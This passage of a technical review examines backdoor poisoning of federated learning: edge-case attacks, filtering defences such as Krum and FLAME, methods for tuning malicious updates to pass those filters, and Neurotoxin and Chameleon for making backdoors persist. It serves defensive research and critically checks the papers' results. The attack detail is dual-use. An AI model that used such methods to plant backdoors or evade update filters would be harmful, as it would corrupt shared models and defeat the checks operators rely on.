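Wang and colleagues claim that their attacks succeed when the attacker controls 0.5 to 1 per cent of all clients. On CIFAR-10, they tested random sampling with attackers controlling 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 per cent of the 200 clients. The smallest attacker controlled one client, which the server would select about once every 20 rounds, or 25 times in 500 rounds. They also tested attacks at fixed intervals of 1, 10, 20 and 100 rounds. They report that less frequent attacks took longer, but that even the least frequent gradually inserted the backdoor if training ran long enough. Sun and colleagues had inferred that attacks weaken once fewer than 1 per cent of clients are malicious. When the backdoor targets rare inputs, having so few malicious clients slows the attack but doesn't necessarily stop it.

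However, an attacker's weight in the average can exceed its share of the clients. Honest clients in the CIFAR-10 experiment held 250 pictures on average. Under the paper's averaging rule, an attacker that trained on all 784 aircraft pictures would have at least a quarter of the weight in a ten-client round, rather than a tenth. The experiments also began from partly trained models, which were 77.7 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10 and 88 per cent on digits, so they don't show how well the attacks would work from the first round of training.

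To test defences, Wang and colleagues placed one attacker in every tenth round, which corresponds to about 1 per cent of clients in the photograph and tweet tasks and 0.33 per cent in the digit task. Besides norm clipping, they tried three rules that replace the plain average. Krum keeps only the client update closest to the others, Multi-Krum averages several such updates, and RFA (robust federated aggregation) uses a geometric median, which is less sensitive to outlying updates than a mean. The fifth defence, weak differential privacy, adds noise to the global model.

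| Defence | Data poisoning, CIFAR-10 | Data poisoning, tweets | PGD, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| RFA | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Multi-Krum | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Krum | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |

These outcomes come from curves and short descriptions, so they do not show how large each success was. Norm clipping and RFA slowed data poisoning, but attackers still implanted the backdoor over repeated rounds. The norm bound was 2 for the photographs and 1.5 for the tweets. Over 500 rounds, an attacker with an average share of the data could take part 50 times and move the CIFAR-10 model by up to 0.2 each time, for a total of up to 10.

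Data poisoning alone failed against Krum because its updates were too far from the honest ones. PGD kept them close enough, but only after tuning. With the allowed distance set to 2 on CIFAR-10, the attack did not get past Krum, Multi-Krum or RFA, so Wang and colleagues lowered the limit and kept lowering it during training. Their result therefore assumes an attacker who knows or can guess the defence. When Krum selects the malicious update, it discards every honest update in that round, which strengthens the attack.

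The evidence on noise is less clear. In their introduction, Wang and colleagues list weak differential privacy among the defences that their attacks withstand. But in a later CIFAR-10 test, they found that adding noise could defend against the backdoor, but that it lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures. Both can be true if stopping the backdoor takes more noise than an operator would want to use, but the paper does not establish how much accuracy the operator would lose. One reviewer also doubted that the noise had been calibrated properly.

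Another reviewer objected that the paper tested too few defences and asked for results against the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean, which combine updates separately for each parameter and limit the influence of extreme values. Wang and colleagues state that they do not claim to defeat every defence, and leave open whether any defence would stop their attacks. Sreenivasan is less cautious on the web page for *Attack of the Tails*, writing that "we finally conclude the saga" of papers on whether federated learning is vulnerable.

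"Attack of the Tails" also tested whether a larger network is easier to backdoor, a question Sun and colleagues had left open. A wider version of the CIFAR-10 network and tweet models with more units were both easier to backdoor. Shrinking the network made the attack harder but also reduced main-task accuracy, which limits its use as a defence.

### When honest clients hold the same inputs

If the attack depends on honest clients lacking edge-case examples, giving them some should weaken it. Wang and colleagues tested this by dividing the examples between the attacker and a few honest clients, whose examples had the correct labels. In one version, the attacker held half the examples and about 2 per cent of honest clients shared the rest. In another, the attacker held a tenth and about 5 per cent of honest clients shared the rest.

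The attack weakened in all five tasks as honest clients received more of the examples, which strongly supports the explanation based on missing data. But it remained relatively strong with an even split, which surprised a reviewer who expected equal numbers of right and wrong labels to cancel out.

Part of the answer may be that the attacker trained more often than each honest client. On CIFAR-10, the attacker and the honest clients each held half of the 784 aircraft pictures, or 392. The attacker trained on its 392 wrongly labelled pictures every tenth round. The server selected only about one honest client in 20 per round, so in ten rounds the honest clients would have used about half of their pictures, or 196. The model would then have seen twice as many wrong labels as right ones. When the attacker held a tenth of the pictures and the honest clients held the rest, the same calculation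 gives about 78 wrong labels to 353 right ones. An even split of the pictures therefore favoured the attacker, and an attacker picked at random as rarely as any single honest client would have done worse.

### From adversarial examples to backdoors

Wang and colleagues also argue theoretically that backdoors are hard to avoid. Their Theorem 1 starts from adversarial examples, the slightly altered inputs that an honestly trained model gets wrong. It concerns a fully connected network, in which each layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix $W_l$ and then replaces negative values with zero. They assume that no layer can lengthen a vector ($\lVert W_l \rVert \le 1$).

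Let $D$ be the set of ordinary examples, and let $X_l$ be a matrix with one row for each example in $D$ and $D_{\text{edge}}$, containing the vector that layer $l$ receives for that example. The theorem has two further conditions:

- For every edge-case input, some alteration shorter than $\varepsilon$ makes the current network give the attacker's chosen label.
- For at least one layer $l$, the matrix $X_l X_l^{\top}$ is invertible, which means that no row of $X_l$ is a combination of the others.

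The attacker can then replace the weights of that one layer with new weights $W'_l$, so that the network gives the chosen label on every unaltered edge-case input and behaves as before on every example in $D$. The change has a bounded size:

$$\lVert W'_l - W_l \rVert \le \frac{\varepsilon \sqrt{|D_{\text{edge}}|}}{\rho_l}$$

Here $|D_{\text{edge}}|$ is the number of edge-case examples. $\rho_l$ is the smallest singular value of $X_l$, which is close to zero when one row is almost a linear combination of the others.

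In the proof, the attacker makes the layer treat each unaltered edge-case input as if it were the adversarial version. Let $x_l$ be the vector that the layer receives for an input, and let $e_l$ be the amount by which the adversarial alteration would change that vector. The attacker looks for a weight change $\Delta = W'_l - W_l$ that satisfies

$$\Delta x_l = 0 \ \text{ on } D, \qquad \Delta x_l = W_l e_l \ \text{ on } D_{\text{edge}}$$

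On ordinary examples, the layer's output stays the same. On an edge-case input, it becomes $W_l(x_l + e_l)$, the output that the adversarial version would have produced. The later layers then turn it into the chosen label. These two requirements are linear equations in $\Delta$, and the second condition guarantees a solution. No layer lengthens a vector, so each $e_l$ is shorter than $\varepsilon$. Combining all the edge-case examples contributes the factor $\sqrt{|D_{\text{edge}}|}$, and solving the equations contributes $1/\rho_l$.

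For example, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 100 edge-case examples and $\rho_l = 0.5$, the bound is $0.1 \times 10 / 0.5 = 2$.

The proof also shows how small the change can be. For an edge-case input $x$ and an ordinary input $x'$, subtracting one equation from the other gives a minimum of $\lVert W_l e_l \rVert / \lVert x_l - x'_l \rVert$. If the network represents the two inputs in nearly the same way, the attacker may need a large change to separate them. This supports choosing targets far from ordinary data.

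A reviewer doubted the invertibility condition because the activations of real networks tend to be highly correlated. The condition also requires the layer to receive at least as many numbers as there are examples, since otherwise the rows of $X_l$ cannot be independent. The CIFAR-10 task had 50,000 ordinary training pictures and 784 aircraft, but the network's final fully connected layer received only 512 numbers, so the theorem does not cover the layer to which it would most naturally apply. The theorem also guarantees unchanged behaviour only on the listed examples, not on new ordinary inputs.

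Wang and colleagues conclude from the theorem that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples, an unsolved problem. That conclusion is too strong for federated learning. The theorem shows that backdoored weights exist near the current ones, but a defence can work by preventing the attacker from reaching them. The proof does not consider averaging, clipping or honest clients whose updates counteract the attacker's.

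### How hard detection is

Two further results concern a defender who examines the finished model. In Proposition 1, the defender has the network $f$ and a function $g$ that gives the correct output for every input, and wants to know whether $f$ always matches $g$. Wang and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the network.

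The proof turns a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. The problem is to decide whether any assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". For $m$ clauses, the network adds up a score of at most 1 for each clause, subtracts $m - 1$ and replaces a negative result with zero. Its output can be positive only if some assignment satisfies every clause. Since $g$ is set to zero everywhere, anyone who could always tell whether the network differs from $g$ could also solve 3-SAT.

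This worst-case result shows that no efficient method can check every possible network unless all NP problems have efficient solutions. It does not show that the networks produced by actual attacks are hard to check. The problem is also broader than detecting backdoors, because any honest mistake makes $f$ differ from $g$. A defender may only need to find a particular suspicious behaviour, or to notice a malicious update before it enters the model.

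Proposition 2 concerns defenders who search for a backdoor by following gradients, which measure how small changes to an input alter the output. For inputs spread uniformly over a cube, Wang and colleagues claim they can construct two functions that differ only in a tiny region. Outside that region, both functions and their gradients are zero, so a gradient search that starts there has nothing to follow.

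The July 2020 version of *Attack of the Tails* contains a mistake in its proof. It defines the region as all inputs whose average coordinate is at least 1/2 and claims that this region's share of the cube is at most $e^{-n/2}$, where $n$ is the number of coordinates. But the average of uniform coordinates is as likely to be above 1/2 as below it, so the region fills half the cube. Raising the threshold to 3/4 repairs the proof, because Hoeffding's inequality, which the proof uses, then limits the share to $e^{-n/8}$. The claim therefore holds for an artificial pair of functions. One reviewer asked how strong the assumption of uniformly distributed data is, and another asked whether the edge-case sets in the experiments occupy such small regions.

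### Who pays for filtering

Wang and colleagues worry that failures caused by edge-case backdoors would fall on small groups, such as people whose clothing, handwriting or language is rare in the training data. They do not expect these failures to be frequent or to affect many users.

Defences that reject unusual updates can harm the same groups. In one CIFAR-10 test, Wang and colleagues gave correctly labelled pictures of Southwest aircraft to ten honest clients and wrongly labelled ones to the attacker. Krum never accepted an update from any of these honest clients. Multi-Krum accepted some, but only when several of them were in the same round. Adding more noise also reduced accuracy on Southwest aircraft more than accuracy on CIFAR-10 as a whole.

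In another test, one of 91 honest clients held 588 extra pictures of aircraft from a different airline, WOW, all correctly labelled. Krum rejected this client along with the attacker, which kept ASR low but left the model unable to recognise the WOW aircraft. Without a defence, the model worked better for that client but also learned the backdoor.

Later studies also found that defences reject honest clients. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) describes a study by Touat and colleagues in which standard robust aggregation tended to filter out honest clients with statistically rare data, particularly from minority groups. *FUSE* (2026) reports results for a defence that screened updates by length, in a form of federated learning that gives extra weight to clients on whose data the model performs badly. The defence rejected 22.2 to 35.7 per cent of submissions from the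 worst-served fifth of honest clients, and up to 91.7 per cent under the most damaging attack. It caught only 61.1 to 68.6 per cent of malicious submissions.

The method proposed in *FUSE* rejected at most 9.7 per cent of those honest submissions and at least 85.7 per cent of malicious ones, so the trade-off may depend on how a defence filters. These tests covered malicious updates in general rather than edge-case backdoors, where an attacker can train its update to resemble that of an honest client with unusual data. Norm clipping affects such honest clients less than rejection does, because it shortens their updates but still includes them in the average, which also lets an edge-case attacker keep contributing.

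## Defences that filter client updates, and attacks built to pass them

Norm clipping limits only the length of an update, so researchers have also designed filters that compare updates with each other or with a reference, then discard those that look wrong or let the majority override them. Each filter relies on an assumption about how malicious updates differ from honest ones, and attackers have usually responded by making that assumption false.

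### Comparing updates with each other

Krum (Blanchard and colleagues, 2017) assumes that honest updates lie close together and that most clients are honest. As Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Hammer and Anvil*, the server allows for $m$ malicious clients among $n$ and scores each update by the sum of its distances to its $n - m - 2$ nearest neighbours. The server then applies only the update with the lowest score to the global model in that round. The rule requires $2m + 2 < n$.

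Suppose seven clients train a model with one parameter, and the server allows for one malicious client. Each update's score is then the sum of its distances to the four nearest updates. Six honest clients send 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6 and 2.4, and the attacker sends 6.0.

| Update | Distances to the four nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 1.2 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 1.0 |
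| 1.3 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 1.6 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 2.4 | 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 | 4.0 |
| 6.0 (malicious) | 3.6, 4.4, 4.5, 4.7 | 17.2 |

Krum picks 1.3, whereas the plain average would have been 2.14. (Some versions square the distances first, which gives the same choice here.) But if the attacker sends 1.45 instead of 6.0, the malicious update scores 0.6, the lowest of the seven, and Krum adopts it in full. This moves the result only from 1.3 to 1.45, but the attacker can do the same again in the next round.

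Multi-Krum, which averages the best three of the original seven updates, gives 1.33. The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, which Yin and colleagues studied in 2018, work on each parameter separately. The median is 1.5, and a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values is 1.6. Both methods assume that honest values outnumber extreme ones. The attacker still shifts the median, which would be 1.4 with only the six honest values. A shift of 0.1 matters little for one parameter, but an attacker can cause a similar shift in all of them at once.

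FoolsGold, which Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh proposed in 2018, assumes that clients working for the same attacker share a goal, so their updates should resemble each other more than honest updates do. The server gives less weight to clients whose updates have pointed in similar directions over time. This requires honest clients to have varied data, and it cannot detect an attacker who controls only one client, because no other client is sending similar malicious updates.

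In the robust learning rate defence (Ozdayi and colleagues, 2021), the server counts how many client updates would raise each parameter and how many would lower it. If the larger group's lead is below a set threshold, the server moves the parameter in the opposite direction to the average update. With 20 clients and a threshold of 8, a split of 12 to 8 gives a lead of only 4, so the server reverses the change. The method assumes that a backdoor depends on parameters that only a few clients push in the same direction. But updates from honest clients with different data can also conflict, and the server then reverses useful changes.

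In FLTrust (Cao et al., 2021), the server computes its own update from a small clean dataset. It gives more weight to client updates whose direction is closer to that of its own update, and ignores those that point away from it. The clean data has to represent the clients' data reasonably well. In DeepSight (Rieger et al., 2022), the server instead inspects each client's model for signs of what data it was trained on. Rieger et al. assume that an attacker trains on an unusually narrow set of examples, many with the attacker's chosen label, and that this leaves traces in the model's output layer.

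### FLAME

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, combined filtering with clipping and noise. They accept that an attacker can make a malicious update look as honest as it likes. Doing so should weaken the update, though, and the other two steps can then remove what remains. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It measures the angle between every pair of updates, groups those that point in similar directions into a cluster containing more than half of the clients, and discards the rest.
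2. It clips the remaining updates to the median length of all the updates it received, including the discarded ones.
3. It averages them and adds Gaussian noise in proportion to that median length.

Scaling an update does not help the attacker in the first step, because the update's direction stays the same. The first two steps rely on an honest majority. When Nguyen and colleagues raised the malicious share above 50 per cent, the defence failed because the majority cluster consisted mostly of malicious updates.

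Their main comparison used the constrain-and-scale attack of Bagdasaryan and colleagues on three tasks: predicting words in Reddit posts, classifying CIFAR-10 photographs, and spotting malware in the network traffic of household devices. The CIFAR-10 experiment had 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. Each cell below gives ASR followed by main-task accuracy, in per cent.

| Defence | Reddit | CIFAR-10 | Network traffic |
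|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 22.6 | 81.9 / 89.8 | 100 / 100 |
| Krum | 100 / 9.6 | 100 / 56.7 | 100 / 84.0 |
| FoolsGold | 0 / 22.5 | 100 / 52.3 | 100 / 99.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0 / 22.0 | 0 / 50.1 | 0 / 87.7 |
| Clipping and noise | 14.0 / 18.9 | 0 / 78.9 | 14.8 / 82.3 |
| FLAME | 0 / 22.3 | 0 / 91.9 | 0 / 99.8 |

FoolsGold worked only on Reddit, where honest updates differ most because people write about different things. The median stopped every backdoor, but on CIFAR-10 the model's accuracy was 42 percentage points below the 92.2 per cent that ordinary training reached without an attack. Nguyen and colleagues implemented the rival defences themselves, so these results also depend on the quality of their code and tuning.

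They also tried three other attacks on CIFAR-10. FLAME reduced ASR from 93.8 to 3.2 per cent for an attack that divides the trigger among several clients, from 42.8 to 4.0 for the edge-case attack, and from 56.1 to 0.5 for PGD. They claim that main-task accuracy fell by less than 0.4 per cent in all experiments, but in their own results it fell by 5.0 points in the edge-case test and by 3.7 in the PGD test.

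The filter contributed less on CIFAR-10 than its place in the design suggests. Only 23.8 per cent of the updates it rejected were malicious, barely more than the 20 per cent expected from random selection. Clipping and noise must therefore have provided much of the protection there. The filter did better on network traffic, where it accepted no malicious updates.

Another test on network traffic shows why it helps to combine noise with filtering and clipping. With 40 malicious clients among 100, noise alone had to reach a standard deviation of 0.10 to stop the backdoor completely, and that much noise cut accuracy to 54.2 per cent. After filtering and clipping, a standard deviation of 0.01 was enough, and accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues also derive the amount of noise needed, but their proof covers only linear models, and they rely on experiments for neural networks.

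They then attacked their own filter in a test with 200 clients, 80 of them malicious. Each malicious client poisoned a random share of its data, between 5 and 20 per cent, so that no clear gap separated the malicious updates from honest ones. With filtering alone, the ASR was 100 per cent. The full defence reduced it to 0, although it identified very few of the malicious updates. This supports the idea that hiding weakens an attack, but the attacker only varied its data and did not optimise its updates against all three steps.

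### Hiding within the normal variation

A general method for passing filters predates FLAME. In *A Little Is Enough* (2019), Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg showed that malicious clients can stay within the spread of honest updates and still do damage, provided they all shift their updates in the same direction.

A simple model shows why this works. Suppose that honest updates vary independently around their average, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ parameters. Two honest updates are then typically $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma\sqrt{d}$, or about $1.41\,\sigma\sqrt{d}$, apart. Now suppose that a malicious client sends the honest average, but with every parameter moved by $0.5\sigma$ in a direction of its choice. Its distance from a typical honest update is

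$$\sqrt{\sigma^2 d + 0.25\,\sigma^2 d} \approx 1.12\,\sigma\sqrt{d}$$

The malicious update is closer to the honest updates than they are to each other, so Krum would prefer it.

Averaging doesn't remove the malicious shift either. If 4 clients out of 20 are malicious, they move the average by $4/20 \times 0.5\sigma = 0.1\sigma$ per round in every parameter. Random differences among the 16 honest clients move it by about $0.2\sigma$, but in a new direction each round. After 100 rounds, the random movement has grown to about $2\sigma$ and the malicious shift to $10\sigma$, unless honest training reverses the malicious shift. Real updates are less regular than in this example, and the attacker has to estimate the honest average and spread from the clients it controls.

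### Changing only part of the model

A filter that measures the distance between whole models can miss a change confined to a small part of them. If an attacker changes a tenth of the parameters by the same amount each, the Euclidean distance is $\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 32 per cent, of what it would be if the attacker changed all of them by that amount. To exploit this, an attacker can find the layers its backdoor depends on and leave the others as honest training would have set them.

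Shi, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Practical Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning Systems*, did something similar with individual neurons. They observed that many neurons in a large network hardly change during training. Their attacker controlled one client, looked for such neurons that also responded to the trigger, and trained the backdoor into those while freezing the rest. Honest clients are unlikely to overwrite these neurons, and ordinary accuracy depends little on them.

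Shi and colleagues tested the attack on retina disease detection, face recognition, loan prediction and malicious-comment detection. Changing about 10 per cent of the neurons gave an ASR of over 90 per cent on the retina and face tasks. In loan prediction, main-task accuracy fell by about 4.3 per cent, compared with 21.3 per cent for an earlier attack that scaled up the whole update. They report that Krum, Multi-Krum, a median-based rule and FoolsGold had limited effect. Differential privacy and pruning, which removes little-used neurons, weakened the backdoor but reduced main-task accuracy too much to be practical.

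The attack also worked in four software packages for federated learning, including TensorFlow Federated. This is a useful check on the implementation, but it does not show that an attacker could get the same update into a running commercial service.

### Passing several checks at once

An attacker who tunes an update to look normal on one measure may make it stand out on another. For instance, shrinking an update reduces its distance from the others but leaves its direction unchanged, so a server that also compares angles might still catch it. Li, Ye and colleagues (2023) argue in *3DFed* that attacks designed for a single objective fail when the server examines updates from several perspectives, and that many existing attacks need more information about the system than a real client would have.

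The attacker learns about the defence from the training process. It hides a small marker in its update and looks for traces of it in the next global model. If the marker has disappeared, the server probably rejected the update, and the attacker changes how it disguises its next one. The attacker doesn't need to know the defence in advance, but it has to take part often enough for the feedback to stay useful.

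In *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023), Fang and Chen report that their attack also evaded the defences and reached a high attack success rate in most of the tests. By 2023, then, a filter's success in its original tests was weak evidence that it would withstand an attacker who had studied it.

### Hammer and Anvil

In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux and colleagues try to explain both the filters and the attacks that pass them in terms of $\delta$, the distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one. A filter works best when $\delta$ is large, because the malicious updates then stand apart from the honest majority. An attacker can pass the filter by making $\delta$ smaller.

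Fine-tuning works best when $\delta$, the attack's change to the parameters, is small. The server trains the aggregated model further on clean data, which moves the parameters back towards the values they would have had without the attack. A few steps are enough to undo a small change, but undoing a large one moves the model so far that it also loses accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Suppose a filter stops every attack with $\delta$ above $\delta_1$ and fine-tuning removes every backdoor with $\delta$ below $\delta_2$. An attack on a server that uses both can succeed only if its distance $\delta$ falls in the gap between $\delta_2$ and $\delta_1$. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that for some pairs of defences $\delta_2$ is at least as large as $\delta_1$, which would leave no gap.

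They adapted an existing fine-tuning method that starts with a high learning rate. The original method often ruined federated models, so they capped the size of each training step. Their server needed 2,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, or 4 per cent of the training data, slightly fewer than the average client held.

The attacker in their tests is stronger than any described so far. It knows the server's rule and settings, and it sees every honest update in the round before sending its own. Against Krum, it searches along the line between the honest average and the update it wants to send, and picks the most harmful point that Krum would still select. An ordinary client could not see the other updates. Surviving this attacker is therefore strong evidence for a defence, but failing against it is weaker evidence of how the defence would perform in practice.

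The tests used 20 clients and CIFAR-10. The table shows how many malicious clients it took to break each defence with and without fine-tuning. The last two columns give results for the combined defence at the breaking point, or with eight malicious clients if it never broke. Fenaux and colleagues appear to count a defence as broken once ASR passes 50 per cent.

| Defence | Needed to break it alone | Needed with fine-tuning | ASR | Main-task accuracy |
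|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |

Multi-Metrics, a 2023 filter, scores updates by two kinds of distance and by angle, and keeps the 30 per cent with the best scores. Median of means splits the updates into random groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. One malicious client defeated fine-tuning alone, with an ASR of 87.5 per cent. FLAME had reduced ASR to between 0 and 4 per cent in the tests in its original paper, but attacks against it reached an ASR of 55.6 per cent with two malicious clients and 98.3 per cent with eight.

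The three combinations that worked all discard suspicious updates, while the two that failed let every client contribute. This only partly fits the theory. Fenaux and colleagues class norm clipping as a defence that removes any attack above a certain distance, but their own attacker got past it by sending updates of exactly the permitted length.

The three successful combinations count as "undefeated" only under the study's 50 per cent threshold. With Multi-Metrics, more than a third of trigger inputs still produced the attacker's output, which may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. The combinations also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by between 5 and 10 points, compared with 84.6 per cent for an undefended model with eight malicious clients.

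Fenaux and colleagues may also not have tested the combined defences against the strongest attacks. They reused the attacks they had built against the filters, arguing that the best attack on a filter is also the best attack on the combination. That follows if distance alone decides whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor. The work of Shi and colleagues suggests that the location of the change matters too, because training on clean data may barely change neurons that ordinary inputs rarely use. Fenaux and colleagues did test Neurotoxin, which favours parameters that honest clients seldom change, and its ASR stayed below 4 per cent even with eight malicious clients, but they did not adapt it to the defence.

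Newer filters have had less testing of this kind. Fenaux and colleagues outline attacks on four from 2025:

- MARS looks for neurons that seem to carry a backdoor.
- MASA makes each model unlearn the main task and checks whether it loses accuracy unusually fast.
- BART-FL compresses the updates and groups them by direction.
- AlignIns compares the direction of each update and the signs of its largest changes with those of the others.

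They expect these attacks to succeed because the filters resemble Krum and Multi-Metrics, but they did not test this. In the introduction they claim to break 13 defences, but their experiments cover seven, including their own fine-tuning method and two versions of median of means. It is therefore still unknown whether the 2025 filters withstand an adaptive attacker.

### The conflict with secure aggregation

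All these filters need information that secure aggregation hides. Krum needs the distance between every pair of updates, or 4,950 distances for 100 clients. The robust learning rate needs to know whether each client would raise or lower each parameter, and FoolsGold needs a record of each client's past updates. An operator who wants to filter must either give up secure aggregation or run the filter on encrypted or split data.

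Nguyen and colleagues built a version of FLAME that takes the second course. Each client splits its update into two parts that look random on their own and sends one to each of two servers. The servers jointly compute the angles, clusters and clipped average without either seeing an update. FLAME's ordinary clustering method took too much computation to run this way, so they replaced it with a simpler one. The updates stay private only if the servers don't share what they receive, so a company that ran both would have to persuade its users that it kept the servers apart.

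Norm clipping is easier to combine with secure aggregation. Efficiently proving that a hidden update respects the bound was still a research problem in 2019, but Fenaux and colleagues note that zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, can do this. Fine-tuning is also compatible, because it needs only the aggregated model and some clean data. An operator could therefore use both defences and keep individual updates hidden. In tests by Fenaux and colleagues, however, this combination failed when 4 of the 20 clients were malicious, though it did better than clipping alone, which a single malicious client defeated. The three combinations that withstood the attacks are all harder to run under secure aggregation.

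### Honest updates that look suspicious

In the Krum example, the honest client that sent 2.4 had the second-worst score. It may have had unusual data, but Krum provides no way to check. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues warn that non-IID data undermines robust aggregation in general, because attackers can exploit the differences between honest clients. Nguyen and colleagues point out that Krum assumes honest clients have similar data, whereas FoolsGold assumes their data differ. It is hard to tell which assumption holds when the server cannot see the data.

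Nguyen and colleagues tested FLAME on uneven data by giving each CIFAR-10 client a growing share of pictures from a single class. When the data was very uneven, the filter no longer identified the malicious updates. ASR stayed at 0 because the server added more noise, and main-task accuracy fell only from 91.9 to 91.0 per cent. But the model had almost finished training, which Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge limited the loss of accuracy. Accuracy could fall further if the filter rejected honest clients from the first round onwards.

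When Fenaux and colleagues repeated their experiments with non-IID data, the uneven data helped the attacker against Multi-Metrics but not against FLAME. Two malicious clients were enough to break Multi-Metrics, instead of four, but breaking FLAME took four instead of two. Their three successful combinations still held against eight, with ASR between 12.6 and 37.9 per cent. Main-task accuracy with these combinations was between 70.1 and 74.3 per cent, down from 74.9 to 79.6 per cent when clients had similar data.

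## Backdoors made to last and triggers optimised against the model

Norm clipping and filters limit what an attacker can add to the model in each round. Once the attacker leaves, training by honest clients erodes whatever got through, and early backdoors faded quickly. In a next-word test by Zhang and colleagues, one malicious client took part in each of 40 rounds, long enough for the model to learn the backdoor fully. ASR then fell below 50 per cent within 11 rounds and to zero within 24.

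### Why honest training erases a backdoor

The rough model used earlier for edge-case backdoors, in which honest training removes a fraction $r$ of the shift in every round, also describes forgetting. Once the attacker stops adding to it, a shift of $b_0$ shrinks after $t$ rounds to

$$b_t = (1-r)^t\, b_0$$

With $r = 0.1$ the shift halves in about 7 rounds, and with $r = 0.001$ in about 690. An attacker who wants a lasting backdoor therefore has to make $r$ small.

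Zhang and colleagues attribute forgetting to honest clients changing the parameters that the backdoor depends on. Suppose it depends on a single parameter, which the attacker has raised. If honest clients use that parameter for ordinary inputs, their training will probably push it back down eventually; otherwise it stays roughly where the attacker left it. A real backdoor depends on many parameters, and it fades faster when honest clients change more of them. They change many of them when the trigger consists of common words, because they train on the same words.

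Edge-case attacks reduce the overlap by using rare inputs. With Neurotoxin (Zhang et al., 2022), the attacker can keep a common trigger and instead choose which parameters to change.

### Neurotoxin

Neurotoxin relies on the observation that a small share of the parameters accounts for most of the length of an honest update. The attacker does the following:

1. It takes the change in the global model over the previous round as an estimate of what honest clients will change next.
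2. It marks the $k$ per cent of parameters that changed most.
3. It trains on the backdoor but leaves the marked parameters alone.

The paper's text describes the permitted parameters as the "bottom-k%", but its algorithm excludes the top $k$ per cent, a much milder restriction. With $k = 5$, the attacker can still change 95 per cent of the model. Excluding more parameters does not always make the backdoor last longer. For one set of trigger sentences and 80 attacked rounds, the backdoor's lifespan was 44 rounds with no exclusion, 197 with $k = 5$, 49 with $k = 25$ and 6 with $k = 45$.

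Every test used norm clipping, at the smallest bound that did not harm ordinary training. In the main test, the next-word task with 8,000 devices and 40 attacked rounds, Neurotoxin extended the lifespan from 11 rounds to 67, from 17 to 70 and from 18 to 54 for three sets of triggers, compared with the same attack without the exclusion. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 devices and 250 attacked rounds, it extended the lifespan from 116 rounds to 279.

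The benefit was larger for triggers that honest training would normally overwrite. When a single common word triggered an entire offensive sentence, the backdoor's lifespan rose from 32 rounds to 122. With a three-word trigger, it rose from 78 to 123.

Clipping did not remove these backdoors, but adding noise to it shortened their lifespan. This combination, called weak differential privacy, reduced Neurotoxin's lifespan from 70 rounds to 41 and the ordinary attack's from 17 to 13. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Neurotoxin loses more because noise affects every parameter, including the ones it targets, which otherwise change little. They also tested SparseFed, in which the server applies only the largest entries of the combined update. SparseFed weakened Neurotoxin, which avoids those entries, but did not stop it completely.

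Neurotoxin added little when the plain attack's backdoor already lasted, as it did in GPT-2, a language model with about 120 million parameters. Zhang and colleagues infer that backdoors are harder to erase from large models. But they attacked GPT-2 from round 0 and the smaller network from round 2,000, so the tests differed in attack timing as well as model size.

### Chameleon

*Chameleon* (Dai and Li, 2023) examines how honest clients' pictures affect whether a model forgets a backdoor. Suppose the attacker wants the model to label cars in front of a striped wall as birds. Honest clients' pictures of cars, which the paper calls interferers, work against the backdoor because they look similar to the attacker's pictures but have the label "car". Their pictures of birds, called facilitators, help preserve the backdoor by reinforcing the features that the model associates with the attacker's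 label.

To test this, they planted the striped-wall backdoor by model replacement and then removed one kind of picture at a time from the honest clients' data. The backdoor lasted much longer without the other cars and faded sooner without the birds, while removing any other class made little difference. Since only the honest data changed, this is good evidence that both kinds of picture affect how long the backdoor lasts, though it comes from one backdoor with seven poisoned pictures.

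The Chameleon attack exploits both effects in two stages. The malicious client first trains the layers that turn a picture into an embedding, the list of numbers from which the last layer picks a class. It uses contrastive learning, which moves the embeddings of pictures with the same label closer together and those of pictures with different labels further apart. The trigger pictures are labelled "bird", so their embeddings move towards those of the birds and away from those of the cars. The client then freezes these layers and trains the last one.

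An extra weight is meant to strengthen the pull towards the birds. The printed formula puts this weight inside a logarithm, where it only adds a constant and cannot affect training. But changing the weight did affect the lifespans Dai and Li measured, so their code presumably applies it differently.

All the attack comparisons used clipping. Ten of 100 clients took part in each round, and one of the ten was malicious during the attack. Dai and Li state that they chose the largest clipping bound that did not damage training. They probably meant the smallest, since a larger bound restricts honest clients less.

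On CIFAR-10, after 230 attacked rounds, the striped-wall backdoor had a lifespan of 1,106 rounds, compared with 283 for the best of three other attacks. For cars with racing stripes, which vary more in colour and position, the figures were 264 and 70. Dai and Li also used CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and tried to make the model label bicycles on a black background as castles. They attacked for 150 rounds and measured these lifespans:

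| Defence | Chameleon | Anticipate | Neurotoxin | Plain PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
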